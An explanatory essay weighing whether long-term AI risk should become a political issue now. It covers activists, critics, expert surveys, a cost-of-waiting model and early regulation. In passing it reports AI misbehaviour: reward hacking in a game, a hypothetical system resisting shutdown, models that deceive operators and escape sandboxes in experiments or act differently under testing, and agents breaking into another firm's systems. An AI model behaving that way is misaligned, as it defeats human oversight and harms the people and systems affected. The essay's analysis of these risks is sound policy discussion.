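# Should long-term AI risk be a political issue now, or is it too early?

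## What the dispute is about

Long-term AI risk is the risk of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including the loss of human control over it. Present harms are those that AI systems already cause or are clearly about to cause, such as biased decisions, fraud, job loss, harm to children and strain on local power supply. Campaigners, researchers and politicians disagree about which problem governments should take up, how soon, and how much say voters should have. Some want the public to press for action on long-term risk now. Others call that premature and put present harms first. Still others want governments to act on long-term risk but would rather keep the subject out of mass politics.

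The argument started among AI researchers and later reached companies and governments. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, announced on 11 January 2015 that AI researchers from industry and universities had signed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies. The signatories, now more than 11,000, recommended research and asked nothing of legislators. In March 2023 the Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. More than 27,000 people had signed it by early May. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, released a one-sentence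 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Americans voted in midterm elections in November 2026, which offered a chance to see whether concern about AI changes how people vote as well as what they tell pollsters.

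### Long-term risk and present harms

People could lose control of an AI system without any malice on its part, because developers have to give it a goal and can state that goal badly. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, gives an example. Developers rewarded a program for collecting points in a computer race, expecting it to win, and it learned to go in circles collecting points without ever finishing. That is harmless in a game, but a system far more capable than people might also work out that a shutdown would keep it from its goal, which would give it a reason to resist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated this with an imaginary system whose only goal is to make paper clips. The system seizes the world's resources to make them and fights the people who object.

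Someone could also use an advanced AI model to cause a catastrophe on purpose, such as by designing a pathogen or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. In *Seductive Salience*, the policy writer Anton Leicht counts misuse in biology and computer security among the most pressing risks of advanced AI.

Campaigners often speak of existential risk, a narrower idea that covers only human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered epidemic that killed tens of millions would be a catastrophe, but humanity could recover. In public debate, people often treat the two as the same, but someone who doubts that AI could end the species may still believe it could help kill a great many people.

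Predictive policing is one example of a present harm. The software uses police records to forecast where crime will occur. Where officers have violated civil rights, those violations distort the records and therefore the forecasts, which direct officers back to the same streets. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, cite this problem among the concerns that critics usually call near-term, along with privacy and accidents with self-driving cars. Another present harm is job loss, when an employer gives a clerk's or an illustrator's work to an AI system and the worker has to find something else. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the longer document behind the 2015 letter, already asked which jobs would go first and warned that the resulting income gap might fall along lines of race, class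 and gender.

Russell and his co-authors put jobs, privacy and autonomous weapons under "Short-Term Research Priorities", and systems that surpass human performance in most cognitive tasks under "Long-Term Research Priorities". That division was a reasonable guess about dates in 2015, but it is now outdated. ControlAI, a non-profit organisation that lobbies for a ban on superintelligent AI (AI that far exceeds human abilities), warns that such systems "could arrive before 2030". For anyone who accepts that date, the "long-term" risk may be only a few years away. The "short-term" label is also misleading, because harms from today's systems may last. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that current algorithms perpetuate could have irreversible consequences for inequality.

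Their paper separates four questions that the words "near-term" and "long-term" run together:

- whether the concern is with today's AI systems or with much more advanced ones;
- whether the effects on society come soon or far in the future;
- how certain and well understood those effects are;
- how extreme they are.

A risk can be long-term in one sense but not another, and each sense is a matter of degree. If AI-generated propaganda swung an election, the technology would be current and the effect immediate, but it could damage a democracy for decades.

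Conflating these questions has led people to argue past one another. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who had signed the 2015 letter, argued against Bostrom's case for existential risk by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never depended on an early date. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the underlying disagreement was about how important and tractable the problem was to work on at that time, which a survey about arrival dates could not settle. People still use the name "long-term" for this kind of danger, regardless of when it might arrive.

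### What "political" can mean

People who ask whether long-term AI risk should be a political issue may be asking whether governments should act on it. An issue is political in this sense when it reaches the government agenda, the short list of problems that officials and legislators are working on. Many issues reach it while most citizens pay no attention to them.

A mention in parliament is not enough to put an issue on the political agenda. ControlAI has won attention there for AI risk in Britain, but nothing it has achieved obliges ministers to act. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment that favours more funding for the group, credits about three full-time advisers with 125 signatories from several parties in sixteen months, as well as two debates in the House of Lords. The politicians signed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which asks for binding regulation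 of the most powerful AI systems. They do not necessarily support the ban that ControlAI itself seeks. The Labour MP Alex Sobel also introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI had drafted, but it was a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

People may instead mean that an issue should influence how people vote. This influence is usually called salience, and it differs from how many people hold an opinion when polled. Someone can tell a pollster that AI companies should slow down and then vote on the price of groceries. *Theory of Change*, the strategy of the protest group PauseAI, assumes that most people already want slower AI development. The group thinks there is not yet a body of voters whom politicians would fear to disappoint on the issue. Da Rui and Fournes report in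 *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. She is only one legislator, and the account comes from people who were raising money to build such support, but politicians' incentive to look for public support is familiar.

A third sense is party division, in which supporters of different parties take opposite sides on an issue because their parties do. An issue can be salient without it, since voters of every party can care about the same thing and want roughly the same response. A contributor to the online discussion *Should AI safety be a mass movement?* describes how party division could arise: activists who care about AI usually care about other causes too, and find it hard to keep those causes out of the movement's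 platform. If one party detests one of the added causes, its politicians have a reason to avoid AI safety, whatever they think of the danger.

A person can consistently want government action on AI risk but oppose making it an issue for voters or dividing the parties over it. Suppose she thinks that rules for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) must be technically exact, and that a slightly wrong rule could be worse than none. She may then prefer that officials and experts write the rules while few people are watching, because legislators under public pressure have reason to vote for whatever sounds toughest. PauseAI wants the issue to influence voters, but it also opposes party division. Da Rui and Fournes list polarisation among the strongest objections to their work and say they have organised the group to prevent it. Much of the disagreement therefore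 depends on a factual question, whether an issue can gain voters' attention without dividing the parties.

### Four positions

PauseAI and ControlAI want the public to press for action on long-term AI risk now. PauseAI says it aims to "globally halt frontier AI development until we know how to do it safely", and its volunteers protest, write to politicians and ask them to put AI risks on the agenda. ControlAI briefs lawmakers and says part of its support in the British parliament is due to thousands of messages from the public.

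Critics of the 2023 pause letter put present harms first. The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, and the four objected within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they wrote that the harms from AI "are real and present" and follow from the acts of people and corporations. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks for synthetic media, but thought these were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", Fox Business reported in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

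Brookings set similar priorities in July 2025, but for different reasons. It advised policymakers and researchers to give "the bulk of their time and energy" to more urgent risks, while accepting that developers must eventually deal with existential risk. This advice relied on a judgement that AI progress had slowed and that general intelligence was remote, and progress over the following year has considerably weakened that judgement. The four critics base their case on who is doing harm today, which no forecast can refute, although a forecast might affect whether today's harms deserve nearly all of the attention.

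Leicht wants governments to act on frontier safety but to keep it out of mass politics for now. He would give elected representatives a "low-salience environment" in which to build a record that voters can then judge, which he calls "buying some time to clean up our room before the sovereign comes". He makes an exception for issues such as large-scale redistribution after job losses, which he thinks could never pass without public backing. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, he recommends narrow groups with a definite constituency, such as artists concerned about copyright, over a broad popular movement.

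Prunkl and Whittlestone represent the view that both concerns belong together. They write that "there is not a simple binary choice" between focusing on extreme effects and focusing on effects that are certain. They were discussing what researchers should study, and others have extended the view to what governments should do. When Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, released the extinction statement, he said that bias, misinformation and cyberattacks were urgent too, and that societies can manage several risks at once. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice proposed three American policies meant to address current and future harms together.

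Some campaigners have marched against long-term risks and existing harms together. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, around 300 people marched past technology companies' offices in London in February 2026, in a protest PauseAI organised with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with existing harms. Agreeing on a shared programme is harder than marching together, and Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion between Hollywood writers striking over AI clauses, residents protesting against a data centre and researchers who write about superintelligence.

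These positions rest on disagreements that have little to do with politics. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that the central one is whether to work on problems that are certain or problems that are extreme. The choice depends partly on values. Someone who thinks society owes most to its worst-off members may choose to work on algorithmic injustice, whatever she believes about superintelligence. It also depends on whether people believe early work can achieve anything. The AI researcher Andrew Ng said in 2015 that he did not worry about advanced AI for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody has yet set foot.

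Leicht and PauseAI both take the risks of advanced AI seriously, but they disagree about what politicians will do once voters care. PauseAI expects lawmakers who already believe the experts to find the courage to act. Leicht expects those lawmakers to adopt whichever version of the issue suits the campaigns they were already running.

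## How much evidence government needs, and when to legislate

Most people who say it is too early to make long-term AI risk a political issue argue that nobody knows enough about it to justify a law, while the evidence for other problems is already good. Few claim to know that the danger is unreal. Whether it is too early depends on how likely a catastrophe is and on whether governments would still have time to act once the evidence improved. The second question gets much less discussion.

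### The charge of speculation

The best-known version of this charge is Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" and gave two reasons for talking less about doomsday. It argued that such talk encourages countries to race for powerful AI, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that the talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. An economics blogger complained in Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) that the editors had dismissed the danger "without engagement". The complaint is fair, because both reasons concern the effects of talking about catastrophe, not how likely catastrophe is.

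In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in *Noema* magazine, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues accept that a superintelligent AI could in principle wipe out humanity. The four researchers, one of whom is a vice president at Google, think this is extremely unlikely because so much else would have to happen first. AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a system that killed everyone would destroy its own support unless mining, shipping, chip-making and construction already ran without human labour. It also couldn't kill on a large scale by force unless someone gave it control of weapons of mass destruction. The researchers call such developments "checkpoints" and argue that people would notice them in time to intervene.

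Richards and colleagues compare the demand to prioritise long-term AI risk now with Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God, however unlikely his existence, because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so one such risk would outrank every other problem a government has. They give asteroid defence as an example of sensible priorities. A large asteroid could end civilisation, but societies spend little on deflecting one because an impact is so unlikely.

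The asteroid example supports a more modest conclusion than the one Richards and colleagues draw. NASA has searched for dangerous asteroids for decades, and in September 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into one and changed its orbit. Nobody had to show that an impact was likely before NASA did this, because searching and testing cost little compared with the possible loss. Richards and colleagues want some research on extinction from AI to continue, but they object to making it a global priority.

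Critics also pointed to how AI developers behave. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day after the extinction statement, argued that if the signatories believed current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres at once. But a company that stops alone leaves its rivals to carry on, so its decision to continue reveals little about what its staff believe. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and had previously worked at OpenAI, said the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He described Anthropic as "locked in a race to get there first", in a post quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts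 Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Coxon is one man, and he had just quit in protest, but his account shows how developers can fear AI and still keep building it.

In July 2025 Brookings argued that artificial general intelligence was remote. It cited a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce it, and pointed out that GPT-4.5, a new OpenAI model, still made up about 37% of its answers on one measure. Brookings claimed that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician, and that there was therefore "still plenty of time" to make superintelligence safe.

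Only weeks later, in August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. A year later OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay reported in Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* that internal results had made him more confident that progress could extend into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. OpenAI gains from such expectations, and outsiders cannot check its internal results. The survey that Brookings cited was also about current approaches, which developers are free to change. Superintelligence may still be far off, but a government can no longer assume that it has "plenty of time".

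*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) sets out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates how algorithms affect people's rights. The group criticizes the use of probabilities for AI catastrophe. The chance of heads on a coin is a frequency that anyone can check by tossing it many times, while the chance of an AI catastrophe is expert opinion about an event without precedent. The group argues that putting both into the same formula makes the opinion look more precise than it is. It also objects to treating superintelligence as inevitable, because that treats a choice about which systems to build as a fixed condition that policy has to work around.

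Loi and colleagues also complain that dangers get more attention when they are easy to calculate. In one sequence they describe, human rights violations weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and countries that cannot cooperate fail to deal with some later threat to everyone's survival. They consider this about as plausible as a machine escaping control, but say it gets far less attention because it has more steps and is harder to model. They concede that nobody has measured this bias. If the sequence is plausible, it is a reason to consider more long-term dangers, but not a reason to ignore AI.

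Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, repeated the charge in September 2026, telling Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". Nobody would be left to confirm a prediction of human extinction, but researchers can test some of the steps that are supposed to lead there, such as whether a system will deceive its operators or break out of a restricted computer environment to finish a task. According to Financial Express, Anthropic's researchers have seen models do both in controlled experiments. That part of the argument is scientific because the experiments might not have shown these behaviors. The later steps, from a misbehaving program to human extinction, remain conjecture. Eric Xing, a computer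 scientist with a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that an AI system trying to make a deadly virus would most likely fail, because every ingredient, temperature and stage has to be right.

### A low bar for large dangers

The philosopher Huw Price thought that *Nature*'s editors had overlooked an elementary rule of safety: the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price and Connelly (2023) answered the editors within a month in *Nature and the Machines*, and Price (2024) developed the answer in *Big bang, low bar*.

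His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals for the booster rockets, warned that the seals could fail in freezing weather. A NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. NASA's management had put the risk of catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000, but NASA engineers later told the physicist Richard Feynman it was about 1 in 100.

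Price suggests a safety standard for AI at least as strict as commercial aviation's, which is roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. The comparison is loose because airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day and learn from each failure, while nobody can repeat the arrival of superintelligence to see how often it goes badly.

The rule also affects who has to prove what. Price borrows the philosopher Heather Douglas's example of a hospital emergency room, which treats many people who turn out to be well to avoid sending home someone who is having a heart attack. He concludes that people who want to set aside a catastrophic risk should carry the heavier burden of proof. Douglas also uses the example of a criminal court, which accepts freeing some guilty people to avoid convicting an innocent one. A legislature that forbids people to build something resembles a prosecutor at least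 as much as a doctor, so her examples do not all favour early regulation.

Price anticipated the objection that there are no objective probabilities for AI. He replied that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that a government has to work with the rough estimates it has, because doing nothing is also a choice. He is right about governments, but the *Challenger* comparison is weaker, since the engineers had seen damage on seals from earlier flights. AI researchers had nothing comparable in 2023, though the incidents of 2026 have given them some evidence of that kind.

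A harder objection is that the rule would apply to any disaster someone can imagine. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger persuades a man to hand over his wallet by offering a tiny chance of an enormous reward. Price replies that officials should listen only to warnings from people with relevant expertise, and that the probabilities these people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

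Before CERN switched on the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The laboratory had scientists study the possibility. They pointed out that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it, and CERN started the machine. Setting a low bar for investigating risks therefore doesn't commit anyone to believing every alarm, because an investigation can find good reason to dismiss one. No one has yet found an equally decisive reason to dismiss the danger from AI.

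Choosing the right experts is also difficult. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers and professionals. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. The people who knew least about such ideas were also the least worried. Field sees this as a reason to teach the ideas more widely. It could equally mean that people who already find the danger convincing are the ones who read about it, which would make the best-informed experts a self-selected group.

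Price's rule is a test for whether to take a risk seriously, and passing a law requires more evidence than that. An inquiry costs a government little, but a law may be expensive and do harm of its own. The rule also applies to the side effects of regulation, some of which could be very large. If *Nature*'s editors are right that talk of all-powerful AI makes countries race to build it, a government that publicly takes the danger seriously could increase that danger.

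### What waiting costs

David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A government can easily change the course of a new technology but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Publishing an AI model's weights, the numbers that make it work, creates an extreme case because anyone can keep a copy and no later law can recall every copy.

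A simple calculation shows what a government gives up by waiting. Suppose that acting now costs C, whether or not the danger turns out to be real. Let p be the chance that it is real, and q the chance that, if so, a warning comes early enough to act on. If the warning comes, the government pays C', the cost of late action. If none comes, everyone suffers the loss, L. The expected cost of waiting is

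p[qC' + (1 − q)L]

Suppose, for illustration, that C is 1, C' is 2, L is 1,000 and p is 1%. If the chance of a timely warning is 90%, waiting costs 0.01 × (1.8 + 100), or about 1.02, slightly more than acting now. If that chance is 95%, waiting costs 0.01 × (1.9 + 50), or about 0.52, roughly half as much as acting now. A difference of five percentage points in the chance of a warning changes which option is better, even though the size and probability of the danger stay the same.

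The next table repeats the calculation for other values. Acting now still costs 1 throughout.

| Chance that the danger is real (p) | q = 50% | q = 90% | q = 95% | q = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 5.01 | 1.02 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| 10% | 50.10 | 10.18 | 5.19 | 1.20 |

At a probability of 0.1%, a government with these costs should wait. At 10%, it should act even if it is 99% confident of a warning. Much of the disagreement about speculation is about the middle row. Richards and colleagues in effect claim that q is close to 100%, because the checkpoints would be so visible. Price's low bar assumes there will be no warning, so acting now is worthwhile once p exceeds C divided by L, or 0.1% here.

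The formula assumes that an early law works perfectly. If the law removed only half the danger, acting now would be worthwhile only when the chance of a warning was below about 80%, rather than about 90%. The formula also leaves out the harm a badly written law could do by delaying useful medicines, protecting large companies from small competitors or driving development into countries with fewer precautions. If these effects raised the cost of acting from 1 to 5, waiting would be better whenever the chance of a warning exceeded about 50%. Entrenchment, however, favours acting early. If it raised the cost of late action from 2 to 50, waiting would lose almost all of its advantage even with a 95% chance of a warning.

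People also disagree about L. If the loss is only 100 times the cost of acting, a 1% danger never justifies action in this example. If someone counts every generation that extinction would prevent, L becomes practically infinite, and no chance of a warning is high enough to justify waiting. Loi and colleagues object to this step, and add that a larger benefit elsewhere cannot cancel a violation of someone's basic rights.

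But a government can reach a large L without counting future generations. If a law requiring safety tests cost $1 billion, a loss 1,000 times as great would be $1 trillion, well below what the covid-19 pandemic cost the world. The worldwide halt that PauseAI wants would cost far more than $1 billion, so the ratio of loss to cost would be smaller, and justifying a halt would require a higher probability of the loss. So someone can consistently favour testing rules now and think it too early for a halt.

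### What experts forecast

The largest survey of researchers' opinions comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has asked them about AI's future since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, describes the fourth round, carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts invited people who had published at leading AI venues and analysed 1,580 responses. On the general question about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%.

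The researchers also expect advanced AI sooner than they used to. In the first survey, they gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. In the latest, that date was 2042. But the latest survey's date for automating every occupation, which sounds like much the same thing, was 2098. Portfolio reports that the people who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large.

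Such answers call for caution. Only about 10% of the people invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main professional association for AI researchers, declined to take part in an earlier round because he thought many questions assumed an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Who is asked matters as much as how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to an adapted version of the extinction question before the event began. AI researchers had averaged 16.2% on the original question in 2023.

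*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that experts have no track record of predicting general intelligence, and that forecasters have tended to place it 15 to 25 years ahead whenever asked. The latest AI Impacts date, 18 years after the survey, falls inside that range. But this habit cannot explain why the researchers surveyed now give earlier dates than before, because always answering "in twenty years" would make the date later in each survey.

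The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey run from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The survey asked about a more definite event, an AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI improves.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
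| Slow: AI remains a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Individual researchers give much higher estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to keep AI systems to human intentions, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%. Financial Express reported that this was his personal view and that he rates the risk from today's models as low. Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" but also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", International Business Times reported. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania looked at a December 2024 survey in which a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. He concluded that the field cannot agree on anything. Researchers do disagree about the number, but in the example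 above a government would want to act at 25%, and at 1% its decision would depend on the chance of a warning. Expert opinion alone could justify waiting only if experts agreed that the risk was far below 1%.

Survey answers also don't quite measure the p in the formula, because a researcher who says 10% has presumably allowed for the possibility that people will notice the danger and stop it. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents explained their low numbers by saying they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed 10% of humanity. Their answers are therefore closer to the chance that the danger is real *and* no timely warning comes. This makes a low forecast less reassuring for a government deciding whether to wait, because the forecast may depend on laws that the government has yet to pass.

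The same survey offers some indirect evidence about q. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. If such an event happens, the experts gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 15%, far more than the 1% they gave to a global catastrophe by 2030 even with rapid progress. They evidently think a lesser disaster is much more likely to come first, which favours waiting. But they most often expected an error in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack, and legislators would learn little about loss of control from a power cut caused by faulty software.

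Warnings are less useful if AI progresses quickly. Forecasters on both sides told the Forecasting Research Institute that fast progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. If AI systems come to do most AI research, a dangerous system might follow a worrying experiment within months. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how likely this is, and those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

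*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The EU's AI Act took almost four years to go from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its first prohibitions in February 2025. A warning that came a year before the danger would be too late for a process that slow. The relevant probability is also the chance of a warning if the danger is real, and the danger is more often real when AI advances quickly, which is when warnings come late.

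### Two early rules

The Montreal Protocol is the usual example of a law that came in time. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, rose into the upper atmosphere and destroyed the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments signed the protocol in September 1987, months before scientists confirmed that CFCs were responsible for the hole.

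In the first agreement, governments promised only to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. They also agreed to review the science regularly and allowed the limits to be tightened without a new treaty. In 1990 they decided to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries brought their date forward to 1996. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 state by about 2040.

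Both sides of the AI dispute can use this history. Governments acted on incomplete proof, as Price would advise. But they did so thirteen years after the hypothesis and two years after a measured warning, and that warning came in time. Ozone depletion was also an easier problem than AI risk. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could develop substitutes. Scientists could measure ozone and work out how a given cut in emissions would affect it. AI risk has no such measurement, and there is no substitute that would give companies what they hope to gain from more capable systems.

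The European Union's draft AI Act of April 2021 shows how an early rule can fit the technology poorly. The Commission sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It proposed to ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and to put strict duties on "high-risk" uses, such as selecting job applicants or judging whether someone deserves credit. This suited software built for one job, but not general-purpose models, which can draft a poem, screen a CV or write computer code. Because such a model has no single intended purpose, its developer could escape most of the duties, while a small firm that used it for recruitment would have to meet them without knowing how the model worked.

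The gap became obvious when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Council, which represents the member governments, was already adding provisions on general-purpose systems, and Parliament wrote its own in 2023. The Act adopted in 2024 sets separate duties for general-purpose models. The drafters had less excuse for the gap than this sequence suggests, because OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model with many uses, ten months before they published their proposal.

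This example counts against the claim that only long-term risk is too uncertain to regulate. The draft was mainly about present harms. The Commission understood these fairly well but still misjudged the form the technology would take. The mistake was easier to fix than it would have been in a statute already in force, because negotiators could still rewrite the draft. The Montreal negotiators had the advantage of expecting to be wrong about the details and providing for revision. Collingridge similarly recommended choosing decisions that are easy to correct when the effects of a technology are unknown.

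### Rules that start at a stated capability

A legislature can also pass a law now whose main duties apply only if AI systems develop a dangerous capability. The law would name the capability, require developers to test for it and specify what they must do if a model has it. The capability might be giving people without scientific training substantial help in making a pathogen. Until tests showed that a model could do this, developers would only have to run the tests and report the results. After that, they would have to protect the model's weights from theft and prevent the public from using the dangerous capability, and they could not release the model until they could show that they had done both.

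Sceptics should find such a law easier to accept than an immediate restriction, because its costly duties never take effect if dangerous systems are as remote as sceptics believe. If such systems arrive sooner, legislators will already have done the slow work of agreeing what should happen, before any company had a finished product and a reason to lobby for an exception.

In the earlier example, suppose that testing and reporting cost 0.1 and raise the chance of a timely warning from 90% to 98%. With a 1% chance of danger, the total expected cost is 0.1 + 0.01 × (1.96 + 20), or about 0.32, compared with 1 for acting fully now and 1.02 for waiting. If the tests are poor and raise the chance of a warning only to 92%, the total is about 0.92, which is only slightly better than acting now.

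Good tests are hard to write. Testers may miss an ability that users later find, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Legislators could instead use the amount of computing power used in training as the trigger, which officials can measure more easily, but smaller models can become dangerous as methods improve. Someone also has to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Companies took up the idea of thresholds before most legislatures did, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them promised to define the levels of risk they would consider intolerable. But they chose the thresholds themselves, and a company can rewrite a voluntary policy when it becomes inconvenient.

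The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey saw an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Those who expected a restriction early saw Anthropic's decision to hold back a model called Mythos as evidence that AI already had dangerous capabilities. Others thought such restraint by companies would make government action unnecessary. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models it had already released, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

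Even a rule that applies before release may come too late. The Los Angeles Times reported that the roughly 700 AI agents that broke into another company's systems in the summer of 2026 were working inside OpenAI. To cover a case like that, a law would have to require tests during training and before a company uses a model internally, when outsiders may not know the model exists.

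## Whether attention to long-term risk takes attention from present harms

Many critics claim that attention to existential risk from AI reduces attention or resources for present harms, which is known as the distraction hypothesis. For example, legislators and their staff would need months to write a law requiring companies to test AI models during training, and they could spend those months addressing fraud or biased hiring software instead. These critics think governments have already made that kind of trade-off.

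Critics made the claim that focusing on long-term risk distracts from present harms most often in 2023, after the pause letter and the extinction statement. In June, Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, said that people were using "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" to hijack attention from the problem that regulation needed to solve. The same month, Deborah Raji, who researches how to audit algorithms, said that a "sci-fi narrative" was distracting people from problems they could start working on immediately. In October, Joy Buolamwini, whose Algorithmic Justice League campaigns against biased AI, argued that people who rank hypothetical harms above existing ones divert "the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

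### A claim about cause and effect

The distraction hypothesis is true only if present harms get less attention than they would if nobody talked about extinction. Extinction may get a lot of attention, and present harms too little, without one causing the other. The hypothesis could also be true of institutions but false of individuals. A woman who reads about extinction may keep worrying about her job while her government moves its few AI specialists from employment law to superintelligence.

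Richards and colleagues are among the few critics who explain how attention to long-term risk would distract from present harms. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, funders have limited money, and researchers can study only so many problems. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a whole society can end up focused on the same issue. Richards and colleagues make this argument in reply to people who want governments to prioritize every AI risk.

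Critics also argue that rules written with superintelligence in mind may be poorly suited to present harms. A government that restricted the publication of AI models to stop one from escaping control could make it harder for outsiders to inspect models and for small companies to compete with large ones. Researchers who had to fill in questionnaires about extinction might spend less time checking whether their models amplify social biases.

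Attention is limited, but paying more of it to long-term risk need not leave less for present harms. Suppose a parliamentary committee spends 100 hours a year on AI, 80 of them on present harms. Warnings of extinction then lead it to spend 200 hours on AI, half of them on present harms. Present harms now get 100 hours instead of 80, even though their share of the committee's AI time has fallen from 80% to 50%. The extra hours have come from some other subject, such as housing.

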